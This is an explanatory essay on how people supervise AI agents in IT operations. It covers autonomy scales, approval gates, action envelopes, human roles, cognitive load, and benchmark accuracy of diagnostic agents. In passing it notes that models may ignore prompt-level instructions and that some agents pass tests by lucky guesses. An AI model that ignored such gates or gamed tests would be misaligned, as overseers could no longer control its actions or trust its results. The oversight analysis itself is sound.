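# Human supervision of autonomous IT operations: levels of control, human roles and cognitive load

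## What IT operations involve and how they came to be automated

IT operations is the work of keeping computer services available, fast and secure, including handling faults and making changes. Banks, airlines and hospitals depend on people who do this work, usually in shifts, with one engineer "on call" to answer alerts at any hour.

Google calls its version of IT operations site reliability engineering. The *Introduction* to its handbook on the subject lists the team's responsibilities: availability, latency (how long a request waits for a response), performance, efficiency, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning. Google staffs these teams with software engineers, expects them to write programs that replace their manual work, and caps tickets, on-call duty and other manual tasks at half of their time. It does this mostly to limit costs, because a team that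 works by hand has to grow with the traffic.

Most teams work to a service-level objective (SLO), a numerical target short of perfect reliability, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure a company accepts so that it can keep releasing new features. If traffic is even, that budget allows about 43 minutes of complete outage a month. Releases use up much of it. Google estimates that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. This is a rule of thumb, and Google's chapter gives no data for it, but it explains why engineers facing a sudden fault first ask what changed.

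### A fault in a payment service

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in service operations, describes a typical case. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache, a store of data in memory for quick reuse, with no size limit. As memory fills, the program spends more and more time on garbage collection, the routine that frees memory no longer in use, but it frees little because the cache still holds everything. Payments stall during garbage collection. The checkout service times out and retries, which adds to the payment service's normal load, and latency rises until it breaks the SLO.

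Two feedback loops make this worse than a plain shortage of memory, and Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains both. In the first, which engineers call a "GC death spiral", garbage collection takes processor time and slows requests, so more unfinished requests stay in memory and trigger more garbage collection. In the second, retries make an overload grow even when regular traffic stays constant. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, a 1% overload. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the regular traffic. Now 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300, and so on.

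Zhao and colleagues distinguish several things that people tend to confuse during an outage. The fault is the condition that can produce wrong behaviour, here the unlimited cache. The latency alert is a symptom, and the abandoned orders are the impact. The incident is the whole period in which the service fails, or credibly threatens to fail, to meet its objective. They define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. That need not be in the component with the most abnormal readings, since checkout, with its surge of retries, may well look more abnormal than the payment service.

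An engineer who restarts the payment service will probably see latency fall, because the restart empties the memory. But the same code is running, and it starts to fill the same cache again. The restart may also destroy evidence that was held in memory. If the engineer now closes the ticket, the alert will return once the cache has filled. Google's *Eliminating Toil* notes that, in this sort of work generally, resolving today's ticket does nothing to prevent the next one.

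Rolling back the release, which means reinstalling the previous version, removes the unlimited cache itself, but the incident is not over until latency is back within the SLO and the queues have drained. Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original trigger has gone, so the team may have to turn traffic away for a while before the servers recover.

A restart can still be the right response. Google recommends one for servers in a death spiral, provided the team first identifies the source of the failure and then restarts slowly, trying a few servers before the rest. A restart gives the team time to fix the underlying fault, but it is a mistake to count it as the fix.

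### The six stages of an incident

Zhao and colleagues divide the handling of an incident into six stages with different outputs. The right-hand column applies them to the payment service.

| Stage | Output | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether behaviour is abnormal, since when and how severely | Payment latency has been above target for ten minutes |
| Triage | One incident out of many alerts, with a severity and an owner | The payment and checkout alerts belong together and go to the payment team |
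| Localize | A ranked list of places to look | The new payment release first, checkout's retries further down |
| Diagnose | An account of the mechanism, with evidence and remaining doubt | Memory began to grow with the release, whose cache has no limit |
| Mitigate | A plan, an action or an escalation that restores the objective | Roll back the release, then watch latency and queues |
| Learn | A new runbook, test or monitor | A test that fails when the cache outgrows a set size |

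A good result at one stage can still leave the next stage with a poor starting point. For example, a detector may catch the latency within seconds, but triage may then send the incident to the checkout team. That team may spend half an hour studying a surge of traffic that its own service is producing in response to a fault in another service.

The stages also don't have to run in this order. Google thinks engineers are unlikely to work out the full causal chain of a complicated overload during the outage, particularly when different teams own the components. It advises them to look for recent changes and consider reverting them. The payment team might therefore roll back on suspicion and find the cache problem the next morning. They still need to find it, or the developers will ship it again in the next release.

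### From scripts to agents

Engineers began automating operations because they were tired of typing the same commands. Google illustrates the usual progression with failover, the switch from a failed database to its standby. At first someone does it by hand. Then one engineer keeps a script in a home directory, then everyone shares a general script, then the database ships with its own. Finally, the database detects the problem and switches over automatically. Runbooks, the step-by-step procedures for known tasks and faults, developed alongside the scripts. Google, which calls them "playbooks", reports that having one makes repair roughly three times faster than improvising.

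The company's advertising database shows why the last step is attractive. A manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes. The team wanted to move the database onto shared machines, where restarts are frequent, so each failover had to take less than 30 seconds. That was too fast for any procedure involving a person. In 2009 the team finished a program that completed failovers within that limit in 95% of cases, and the time they spent on routine operational tasks fell by 95%.

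The same chapter also describes a failure. Engineers had configured a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a setup program treated any machine with an unused first disk as having no storage configured, and it wiped the whole cluster at once. Google had live copies elsewhere. A person working by hand could have made the same false assumption, but would probably have noticed the problem after the first few machines.

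In 2001 IBM began to promote a more ambitious idea, "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described systems that would manage themselves according to objectives set by administrators. These systems would configure, optimize, heal and protect themselves.

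Their proposed design pairs each managed element, such as a server or a database, with an autonomic manager. The manager runs a cycle of four steps: monitor, analyze, plan and execute. All four steps draw on shared knowledge. For the payment service, monitoring collects latency and memory readings, analysis connects the growth in memory with the release, planning settles on a rollback, and execution installs the old version. The knowledge would include the SLO, the release history and a map of which services call which. Kephart and Chess give a similar example, in which an accounting system installs an upgrade and tests find faulty output in three of the five new modules. The system reverts at once, before it searches the logs for the cause and sends a ticket to a developer.

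Kephart and Chess proposed a research programme without experimental evidence, but they predicted the order of events rather well. Automation would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and later make and act on lower-level decisions. People would still set the goals. Kephart and Chess warned that a self-managing system would reduce human errors in general but greatly magnify any error in those goals.

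Machine learning then automated parts of the cycle, an approach known as AIOps. Zhao and colleagues divide AIOps methods into three generations. The first turns telemetry (the measurements and logs that a service emits) into anomaly scores or predictions. It could flag the payment latency, but an engineer would have to handle the rest of the incident. Second-generation methods also use the structure of the service. They follow which component calls which, so they can rank the payment service above checkout as a possible cause. Most are still fixed pipelines that process every incident the same way.

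The third generation consists of operations agents, most of them built on language models. An agent chooses each query based on what the last one returned. It might detect the latency, query the traces (records of a request's path through the services), find the delay inside the payment service, look up recent deployments, and compare memory before and after the release. If the evidence still fits more than one explanation, the agent can stop and call a person. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a return to the autonomic programme with new tools and new ways to fail, such as stale evidence and unsafe tool use.

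There is little published research on how much authority agents are given to do more than read data. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 20 only advised or investigated, and the other two could change a running system within narrow limits. Bilal and colleagues find the same pattern in a broader literature, with fairly strong evidence for retrieval and diagnosis but much less for action.

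### Where people stand

Two terms describe a person's position relative to an automated action. *Human-in-the-loop* means that the action does not run until a person approves it. For example, the agent traces the latency to the release, prepares a rollback and waits for the on-call engineer's approval. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the automation acts by itself while a person watches and can stop, reverse or correct it. Here, the rollback has already started when the engineer is notified. The engineer sees that the old version cannot read payment records that the new one wrote, and halts the rollback. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own agents, places approval of each plan one level below independent action on its five-level scale.

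Google's handbook criticizes permanent approval steps, arguing that it makes no sense to have someone press a button labelled "Allow system to continue to run" when a failover is well defined. This objection is fair for the failover but weaker for the payment rollback, where the person might know something about those records that the software does not.

*Cognitive load* is the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. It peaks in the first minutes after the payment alert, when the engineer must handle memory graphs, checkout's alerts, a list of the day's releases and a colleague's questions all at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe on-call staff as inundated with data at this point, and one of Google's systems now spends about two minutes gathering context before an alert reaches anyone.

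*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An engineer who has it and sees latency drop after a restart knows that the cache is filling again and expects another alert by evening, rather than assuming the problem is fixed.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of how automation affects the people who work with it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process control in industrial plants and includes examples from the flight deck. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

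In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that comes with little support. The two remaining duties are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring a computer adds to the operator's work. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Her source was a talk at a 1980 symposium, which is weak support for a general rule, but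 the same duplication occurs when an engineer repeats an agent's whole investigation before approving its rollback.

An operator who takes over from automation does the old manual work under worse conditions. Something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has had little recent practice and doesn't know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning doesn't have that time to prepare.

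Automation can also hide a growing fault. Bainbridge observed that a controller which keeps correcting for a failure can "camouflage" it until the trend is beyond control. Suppose the cluster software, which commonly restarts unhealthy processes by itself, restarts each payment server that runs out of memory. For days customers notice little and nobody gets an alert. Then a busy Saturday fills the caches faster than the restarts can clear them, several servers crash together, and the remaining servers have to handle their traffic and the retries. The engineer first learns of the fault when it is at its worst. Bainbridge's remedy was for the automation to watch for unusual movement as well as correct it, which here would mean an alert on the number of restarts.

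Part of her argument has little bearing on computing because it concerns manual control, the fine timing by which an experienced operator brings a plant smoothly to a new level. A rollback requires little of that skill. She also thought that machines should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. A rollback is often the software equivalent of a shutdown, so automation can handle many incidents without raising the problem she described. The problem remains for incidents that a rollback can't safely resolve, such as when a new release has written records that the old version cannot read.

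She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people for those incidents. Google's handbook partly supports this view, and has engineers rehearse outages in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially, and want engineers to design guardrails and evaluate agents instead. Yet on their own scale, people still handle novel, multi-step incidents at every level short of full autonomy, and engineers most need to know how to diagnose a service by hand during those incidents.

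## How authority and human roles are graded

Researchers have graded the division of work between people and machines since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* set out ten levels of automation for remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At level 10 the computer does the whole job without necessarily telling anyone.

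The line between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop falls between levels 5 and 6. Suppose an operations agent has prepared a rollback of the faulty payment release and the on-call engineer is asleep. At level 5 the rollback waits for the engineer's approval and payments keep stalling, while at level 6 it goes ahead without approval, even if it is a mistake.

### Grading each stage separately

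A single level of automation has to describe the whole job, but most systems automate some parts far more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

An agent might collect traces, compare memory before and after the payment release, rank the possible causes, and then suggest a rollback that the engineer has to type in. In this case, acquiring and analysing information is highly automated, choosing the action is only partly automated, and executing it is manual. Cluster software that restarts unhealthy processes does little analysis beyond a health check, but it acts without human approval. Grading each system with a single number would mean ranking one above the other,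 and it isn't obvious which should rank higher.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing levels of automation mainly by how they affect a person's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Their secondary criteria were the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

### A scale for IT operations

Zhao and colleagues adapted this tradition to IT operations. They grade a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. The grade does not depend on the size of the model, the fluency of its explanations or the number of agents working together.

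| Level | What the software may do | What people must do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that someone supplies | Interpret the output and act on it | Valid data and calibrated scores |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | Citations, the origin of each fact, stated uncertainty |
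| L2: read-only investigator | Query telemetry and documents repeatedly | Approve the conclusions and make or approve all changes | Read-only tools, a query budget, an audit log, a rule for when to stop |
| L3: supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, or execute it after explicit approval | Authorize each action | Checks beforehand, a preview, approval, a way to roll back |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions | An action envelope, small-scale trials, checks afterwards, a kill switch |

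In the payment incident, an L0 detector flags the latency. An L1 copilot summarizes the alerts and suggests checking the new release. An L2 investigator pulls the traces and memory graphs itself and reports that the cache has no limit. An L3 operator also prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer agrees. An L4 system rolls back the release by itself, starting with a few servers, because the payment team has already listed this action as allowed. It wakes someone if latency doesn't recover.

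The largest step is from L2 to L3, where the software first gains write authority, the permission to change a running system rather than only read its data. A wrong action can then start a second incident, whereas a wrong conclusion at L2 wastes an engineer's time.

Even L4 is well short of full autonomy. The software may act only within an action envelope, which is the set of actions it may take without a new human decision, along with their limits and conditions. Zhao and colleagues express this as a constraint that the agent's action at time *t*, *aₜ*, must belong to the set of actions allowed at that time. More evidence can raise the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, but it cannot enlarge that set. An agent with 99% confidence that the payment database needs a repair still has to call someone if database repairs are not in the envelope.

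Bilal and colleagues define a level by its contents. In simplified notation, level *k* is

*Lₖ* = (*Rₖ*, *Wₖ*, *Gₖ*)

where *Rₖ* is the set of tools with which the agent may read, *Wₖ* the set with which it may change something, and *Gₖ* the set of gates, meaning checks that it cannot bypass. Gates include policy checks, human approval, rules that a change must start on a small share of servers, and rules for rolling it back.

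For the payment agent, *R* might contain the latency metrics, traces and release history, and *W* might contain one tool, which reinstalls the previous version of the payment service. *G* might contain the engineer's approval and a check that the old version can read the current payment records. If the team replaces the approval with a trial on one server and automatic reversal, the agent has more authority, although its model and tools are the same. A prompt instruction to ask before rolling back would not count as a gate, because the model might ignore it.

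The formula is more useful to an engineer than a label alone because it specifies what to configure, but it takes more work to fill in. Bilal and colleagues also divide write authority into permission to draft a configuration change and permission to apply it. An agent may have the first without the second. Their ladder has four rungs: read-only copilot, tool-grounded analyst, write-limited planner and closed-loop controller.

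### Scales from security and general-purpose agents

Security teams face a similar problem with less time and an active opponent. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels for the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand, and at Level 1 they get ranked alerts and advice. At Level 2 the software prepares a response, such as cutting an infected server off the network, and waits for approval when the action is critical. At Level 3 the software blocks addresses and isolates machines by itself while analysts supervise. At Level 4 the analysts mostly audit and set policy.

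They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

*A* = 1 − (*λ₁C* + *λ₂R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two *λ*s are weights. Human involvement is *H* = 1 − *A*. With both weights at 0.5, the most complex and riskiest task possible (*C* = *R* = 1) gets *A* = *T*, so a trust score of 0.9 puts it at Level 4. With complete trust, risk has no effect. The formula may accurately describe how managers behave, but it would be a poor rule for granting authority, because a team that had watched an agent handle a thousand easy cases well could use it to justify letting the agent act alone in a dangerous one.

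For agents in general, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, says that levels of autonomy can measure how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. The distinction matters because the same word can describe the agent on one scale and the user on another. On one scale in the compendium, the agent is a "consultant" at level 2, where it helps only when someone calls on it, whereas on the best-known scale of user roles, the user is the consultant at level 3 and the agent leads.

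That scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Their example is an agent that researches an economic question on someone's computer. They vary the user's role but keep the model and tools the same.

- As an operator (L1), the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator (L2), the user shares the plan and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
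- As a consultant (L3), the user comments, asks for changes and can pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over.
- As an approver (L4), the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
- As an observer (L5), the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. This distinction fits IT operations well, where a twenty-line script may be allowed to restart servers all night while a far more sophisticated agent is only allowed to read logs.

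Two features of their scale carry over less easily. Its approver sees only selected actions, whereas an engineer working with an L3 system on Zhao and colleagues' scale authorizes every change. They also define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent, so an L4 agent could get all its approvals from software, with no human supervision.

### Four human roles

Most of these scales describe only the software. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about software security, Ghanem (2026) also grades the people. He argues that discussions of human oversight usually treat "the human" as one role when there are three, which differ in authority, timescale and competence. An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor adjusts the limits on what the automation may do, within policy, watches it work inside those limits, stops it if necessary and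 audits a sample of its actions. An accountable owner decides what the system is for and which actions may run without approval, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome.

Ghanem also defines five levels, from L0 (manual) to L4 (full autonomy). He thinks most disputes about oversight are over whether it means approving each action (L2) or supervising within set limits (L3). He writes that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time to judge an action should not count as oversight.

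His operator role covers two different jobs in an incident, working through the evidence with an agent and approving or rejecting a finished proposal. Splitting it gives four roles in all, in order of increasing distance from the individual action: collaborator, approver, supervisor and policy setter. The scales correspond to these roles roughly as follows, leaving out purely manual work and offline analysis.

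| Scale | Collaborator | Approver | Supervisor | Policy setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | L1, L2 | L3 | L4 | Defines the limits of L4 |
| Bilal and colleagues | Copilot, analyst | Write-limited planner | Closed-loop controller | No separate rung |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Ghanem | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4, and policy for all levels |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 to L3 | L4, for selected actions | No exact match | No exact match |

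A level number therefore makes sense only with the name of its scale. At Zhao and colleagues' Level 3, a human approves each action, whereas at Ghanem's the system acts without approval. Phrases such as "human in the loop" are not much more reliable. Mohsin and colleagues use that phrase in the heading of their Level 3, but the analysts there step in only for exceptions, which the same paragraph calls "human-on-the-loop". Buyers of operations products would learn more by asking what happens if nobody responds.

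The roles also demand different things of the people who hold them. The timescales below are typical of on-call work and not measurements.

| | Collaborator | Approver | Supervisor | Policy setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timescale | Minutes to hours, within one incident | Seconds to minutes, before one action | A shift, across many actions | Weeks to months, across many incidents |
| Information needed | Telemetry, the agent's evidence, rival explanations | The exact action, the reason for it, what it could harm, how to undo it | What is running, what has changed, whether service is recovering | Past actions and failures, the cost of outages, legal and business limits |
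| Decisions made | What to check next and which explanation to believe | Approve, reject or change the proposal | Whether to stop, reverse or take over | Which actions may run, within what limits, and who answers for them |
| Typical activities | Querying, testing explanations, correcting the agent | Checking the target and the evidence | Monitoring, handling exceptions, auditing samples | Reviewing incidents, widening or narrowing permissions |
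| Products | A diagnosis and a plan | A recorded decision | Interventions and audit findings | Action envelopes, SLOs, escalation rules |

One engineer may hold all four roles in a week. On Monday she agrees that the agent may roll back the payment service on its own. On Tuesday she watches it do so, ready to stop it. On Wednesday night she approves a database change that the agreement doesn't cover, and on Thursday she and the agent spend two hours on a fault that is new to both. The approval took her a minute, but to make it well she needed to know the exact state of the database at that moment. Monday's decision didn't require such current knowledge, though it will apply to every payment rollback until somebody changes it.

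Mohsin and colleagues place more senior staff further from the action, with junior analysts handling alerts and the most senior handling governance. This is a natural way to organize a large security team, but in IT operations it could leave the least experienced people approving urgent changes, where detailed knowledge of the service matters most.

### How far practice has gone

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems. Fourteen were copilots (L1), six were read-only investigators (L2), none were supervised operators (L3), and two, Nissist and STRATUS, reached L4.

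Nissist works from troubleshooting guides and records of past repairs. It carries out the actions that its software supports and hands the others to an engineer. It was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS separates agents that only read from one that makes repairs and can undo them. It was tested on benchmarks with simulated faults. It is guaranteed not to make things worse under three assumptions: nothing else changes the system at the same time, every action can be undone faithfully, and the risk of each step is limited. The second assumption could fail if a new release of payment software writes records that the old version can't read.

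Neither system has been through a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm. Zhao and colleagues found such evidence in the wider literature only for Narya, which predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures of the machines that host virtual machines and takes preventive action from a short list. Its developers tracked the outcomes for fifteen months, and the evidence is good in large part because the list is short.

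Bilal and colleagues audited 13 systems, including some for running networks, and found one copilot, seven analysts, five write-limited planners and no closed-loop controllers. The five out of 13 can't be compared directly with the two out of 22 because the definitions differ. Bilal and colleagues classify a system that drafts a change as write-limited, whereas Zhao and colleagues rated a system that wrote repair scripts as a copilot because the test covered only whether the scripts worked. Four of the five planners did execute something, mostly in test environments. None of the 13 systems was tested on the complete sequence of proposing a change, having it independently verified, executing it and rolling it back.

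TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* reports a May 2026 survey in which Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions.

| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share of respondents | Nearest level (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% | L0 |
| Recommendations only | 10% | L1 or L2 |
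| Recommendations with manually triggered automation | 60% | L3 |
| Autonomous actions | 28.5% | L4 |

Laliberte said earlier rounds usually split about 20% for alerts, 60% for recommendations and 20% for autonomous actions. He doesn't mention a separate answer for manually triggered automation in those rounds, so the middle categories are hard to compare. The autonomous share is easier to compare, and it rose modestly, from about 20% to 28.5%. Trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, was the biggest barrier to autonomous action for 59.7% of respondents.

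The results differ most at L3, which has 60% of the respondents and none of the audited systems. Much of the difference comes from what each exercise counts. Zhao and colleagues rated published systems by their behaviour in an evaluation, so a product that could act but was tested only on diagnosis would count as an investigator. They excluded marketing claims and covered only systems that use language models. Bilal and colleagues add that companies describe some of their deployed agents only in engineering reports or product documents, or not at all. Few people would write a research paper about a button that runs an existing script after an AI recommendation, even though it is useful.

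The survey has the opposite weakness. "Autonomous actions" could mean an agent that investigates and repairs faults, or software that moves traffic away from a failed link, which networks did long before language models. A company that automates one such action counts the same as one that automates a hundred. The survey also covered only networking, and respondents described their own use without anyone checking what their software could change.

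Both sets of figures can therefore be right. Many companies probably let software act on their networks, with or without a person's approval, while published evaluations of language-model agents doing so remain few and small. The survey does not show whether those actions were good.

### Are levels too coarse to guide design?

Some human-factors researchers think grading automation by level is a mistake. Kaber, and separately Jamieson and Skraaning, argued in 2018 that the levels are too coarse to guide design. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

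An agent that may restart one payment server and an agent that may roll back any release in the company can both be L4, even though they differ greatly in blast radius, meaning how many users and services, or how much data, a wrong action can harm. The level also doesn't specify what the engineer sees on the screen, how long she has to intervene or whether the stop button works, and a designer has to settle all of these.

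Single scales also tend to rest on the assumption that more automation means less human control, which Mohsin and colleagues write as *H* = 1 − *A*. Yet a deployment tool that releases new versions gradually, shows the error rate at each step and lets the engineer undo the release with one click gives the engineer more control than a manual release, while automating more of the work. A scale with full autonomy at the top makes such a tool hard to describe, and it can suggest that every team should be moving toward full autonomy.

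One reply is to grade actions rather than systems. Ghanem considers "should the tester be autonomous?" the wrong question because a single phase of work contains actions at every level. The payment agent might restart a single server without approval, ask before rolling back a release, and have no means of altering payment records. Grading by stage, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, answers part of the same complaint, and Bilal and colleagues' lists of tools and gates supply much of the missing detail. These are good improvements, but adopting them means accepting that one number for a whole system is not enough.

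Defenders of levels can also point to uses other than design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles to sort agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation and industry practice can be based on such a scale. Regulators and customers need a short way to state an agent's maximum level. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates for this, in which an outside body confirms that an agent with a given model and set of tools, in a given environment, operates no higher than a certain level. Adding a tool, such as one that can change a database, would require renewing the certificate.

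How to test for the level is less clear. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding human involvement step by step until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone would rate L5. But this measures how much help the agent needs, and they argue that a capable agent may be designed to ask for help anyway. For an operations agent, directly inspecting its permissions and gates and trying to make it act outside them would be more informative.

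The critics seem right about design, but wrong if they would drop levels altogether. Zhao and colleagues needed a common scale to show that almost all the published systems stop short of changing anything. But a team that writes "L4" in its policy for the payment agent still has to specify, for both the agent and the engineer on call, whether the agent may roll back a release at three in the morning.

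## Working on an incident together with AI

An engineer in the collaborator role works with the agent while the cause of an incident is still unknown. The agent has no finished proposal for the engineer to approve yet, and each has information the other lacks.

### The payment incident, step by step

A latency alert wakes an engineer at three in the morning. By the time she opens her laptop, the agent has collected the latest releases, the owner of each service, and the payment service's latency, memory and traffic graphs. This work is dull but may be the most valuable thing the agent does. Bilal and colleagues point out that the information an operator needs often exists but is hard to find, because it is spread over many tools under inconsistent names.

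The agent then offers three possible causes and, for each, an observation that would count against it.

| Possible cause | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The new payment release uses too much memory | Memory began to rise soon after the release | Memory rose just as fast under the old version |
| Checkout is sending too many requests | Traffic to the payment service has doubled | Latency rose before traffic did |
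| The payment database is slow | Some database queries are taking a long time | Payment calls spend their time elsewhere |

The AI suggests checking whether latency or traffic rose first. The engineer agrees, and the check shows that latency rose several minutes before traffic. The extra requests are therefore probably retries, so she drops checkout from the list. She also drops the database because she knows, though no graph shows it, that the slow queries belong to a nightly settlement job that runs at this hour and has never delayed a customer's payment.

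That leaves the release, and the agent suggests rolling it back. But the engineer knows the release also contains a change that a partner bank has required since midnight, so the old version would fail for that bank's customers. Instead, she turns off the new cache with a configuration switch and restarts the servers a few at a time to clear their memory.

Nobody had written down the bank's deadline where the agent could find it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software development. Coding agents often lack the knowledge of a business and its organization that experienced developers use to fill gaps in written requirements. Some of that knowledge is tacit, and people can often judge a concrete proposal more easily than state the rule behind their judgment. The engineer might never have thought to write "keep the bank's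 change" in a runbook, but she saw the problem as soon as the agent proposed a rollback.

### What joint work requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what people and software need to work together in this way. The paper is theoretical, draws on research into how people coordinate, and predates language-model agents. Three of its requirements apply directly to an incident.

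The engineer and the agent need common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share and can rely on, and they have to keep it up to date. If the engineer turns off the cache without telling the agent, the agent will see memory use level off for no recorded reason and may conclude that the release was never the problem. They also need to predict each other. An engineer who can't tell whether the agent is about to run a small query or a huge search on an overloaded database has to watch it, which takes attention away from the incident. Finally, each has to be able to redirect the other. When the engineer writes "leave checkout, look at the payment servers", the agent should drop checkout and not return to it two queries later.

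Predictability can conflict with accuracy. RCACopilot, a Microsoft system from 2024, collected diagnostic data in predefined steps, then used a language model to classify and explain the incident. Zhao and colleagues note that Microsoft had deployed the collection part before it introduced a language model. An engineer could know in advance what data such a system would collect. But in the largest recent comparison of diagnostic agents, *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents with a fixed procedure or limited data access did much worse than those that could choose each query freely.

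Other evidence favours more structure. Zhao and colleagues cite Flow-of-Action, a 2025 system that guides the agent with the operator's standard procedures. It located the fault in 64.01% of cases, compared with 35.50% for an agent without that guidance. The two findings are compatible if a good procedure helps an agent choose its next query but a rigid one can keep it from making a necessary query. An agent would also be easier to predict if it followed the team's own runbook until the evidence no longer fit, and told the team when it deviated.

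Field studies suggest that people build much of this shared understanding by talking. In *Field Studies of Computer System Administrators* (2004), Barrett, Kandogan and colleagues observed administrators in large corporate data centres. The administrators worked across many separate tools, and coordinating with colleagues was a large part of their job. The *STELLA* report (2017) came out of a workshop where engineers and researchers examined real outages at the engineers' companies. It starts from the fact that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see dashboards, logs and command-line output, and each engineer uses these to build a partial and somewhat outdated mental model. An outage exposes errors in those models, and the engineers correct them as they work, partly by comparing what they know.

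These descriptions of how experts work do not measure which practices shorten outages, but they do raise a problem with using an agent's summary in place of engineers comparing notes. An agent also works from representations of the system, often the same dashboards and logs the engineer uses, so its agreement adds little if both have read the same misleading graph. Two colleagues who know different services are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

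### How often the agent is right

Most evidence on diagnostic agents comes from benchmarks, in which an agent investigates recorded faults without a human partner. Lu and colleagues evaluated ten combinations of agent and language model on 500 faults from a test system for selling train tickets. With the same inexpensive model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, the five agents built to find root causes named a faulty service in 42.6% to 53.4% of cases, while three general-purpose agents, including Claude Code, did so in 77.6% to 79.6%. One of these three improved from 79.2% to 90.0% with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

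Naming the right service is less than a diagnosis, so the researchers also had each agent map how the fault spread from service to service. They scored the links with a measure called F1:

*F1* = 2 × (correct links) / (links reported + links in the true map)

Suppose the payment fault spread along three links: from payment to checkout, from checkout to the website, and from payment to refunds. If an agent reports links from payment to checkout and from payment to the website, only the first is correct, so it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, even though it identified the right service. In the benchmark, even the investigations that ended with the right service scored at most 0.67 on average. The stronger model named the right service more often, but its maps were hardly any better.

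*OpenRCA 2.0*, a 2026 benchmark with labels for each causal step, shows a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy falls from 76.0% for naming a correct service to 61.5% when the agent must also follow a verified causal path, and to 20.7% when it must name the complete set of root causes. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, also documents lucky guesses and cites a study that found coding agents passing tests in the same way. A lucky guess is still useful if the engineer only needs a place to look, but it is dangerous if she relies on the agent's account of the mechanism to choose between repairs.

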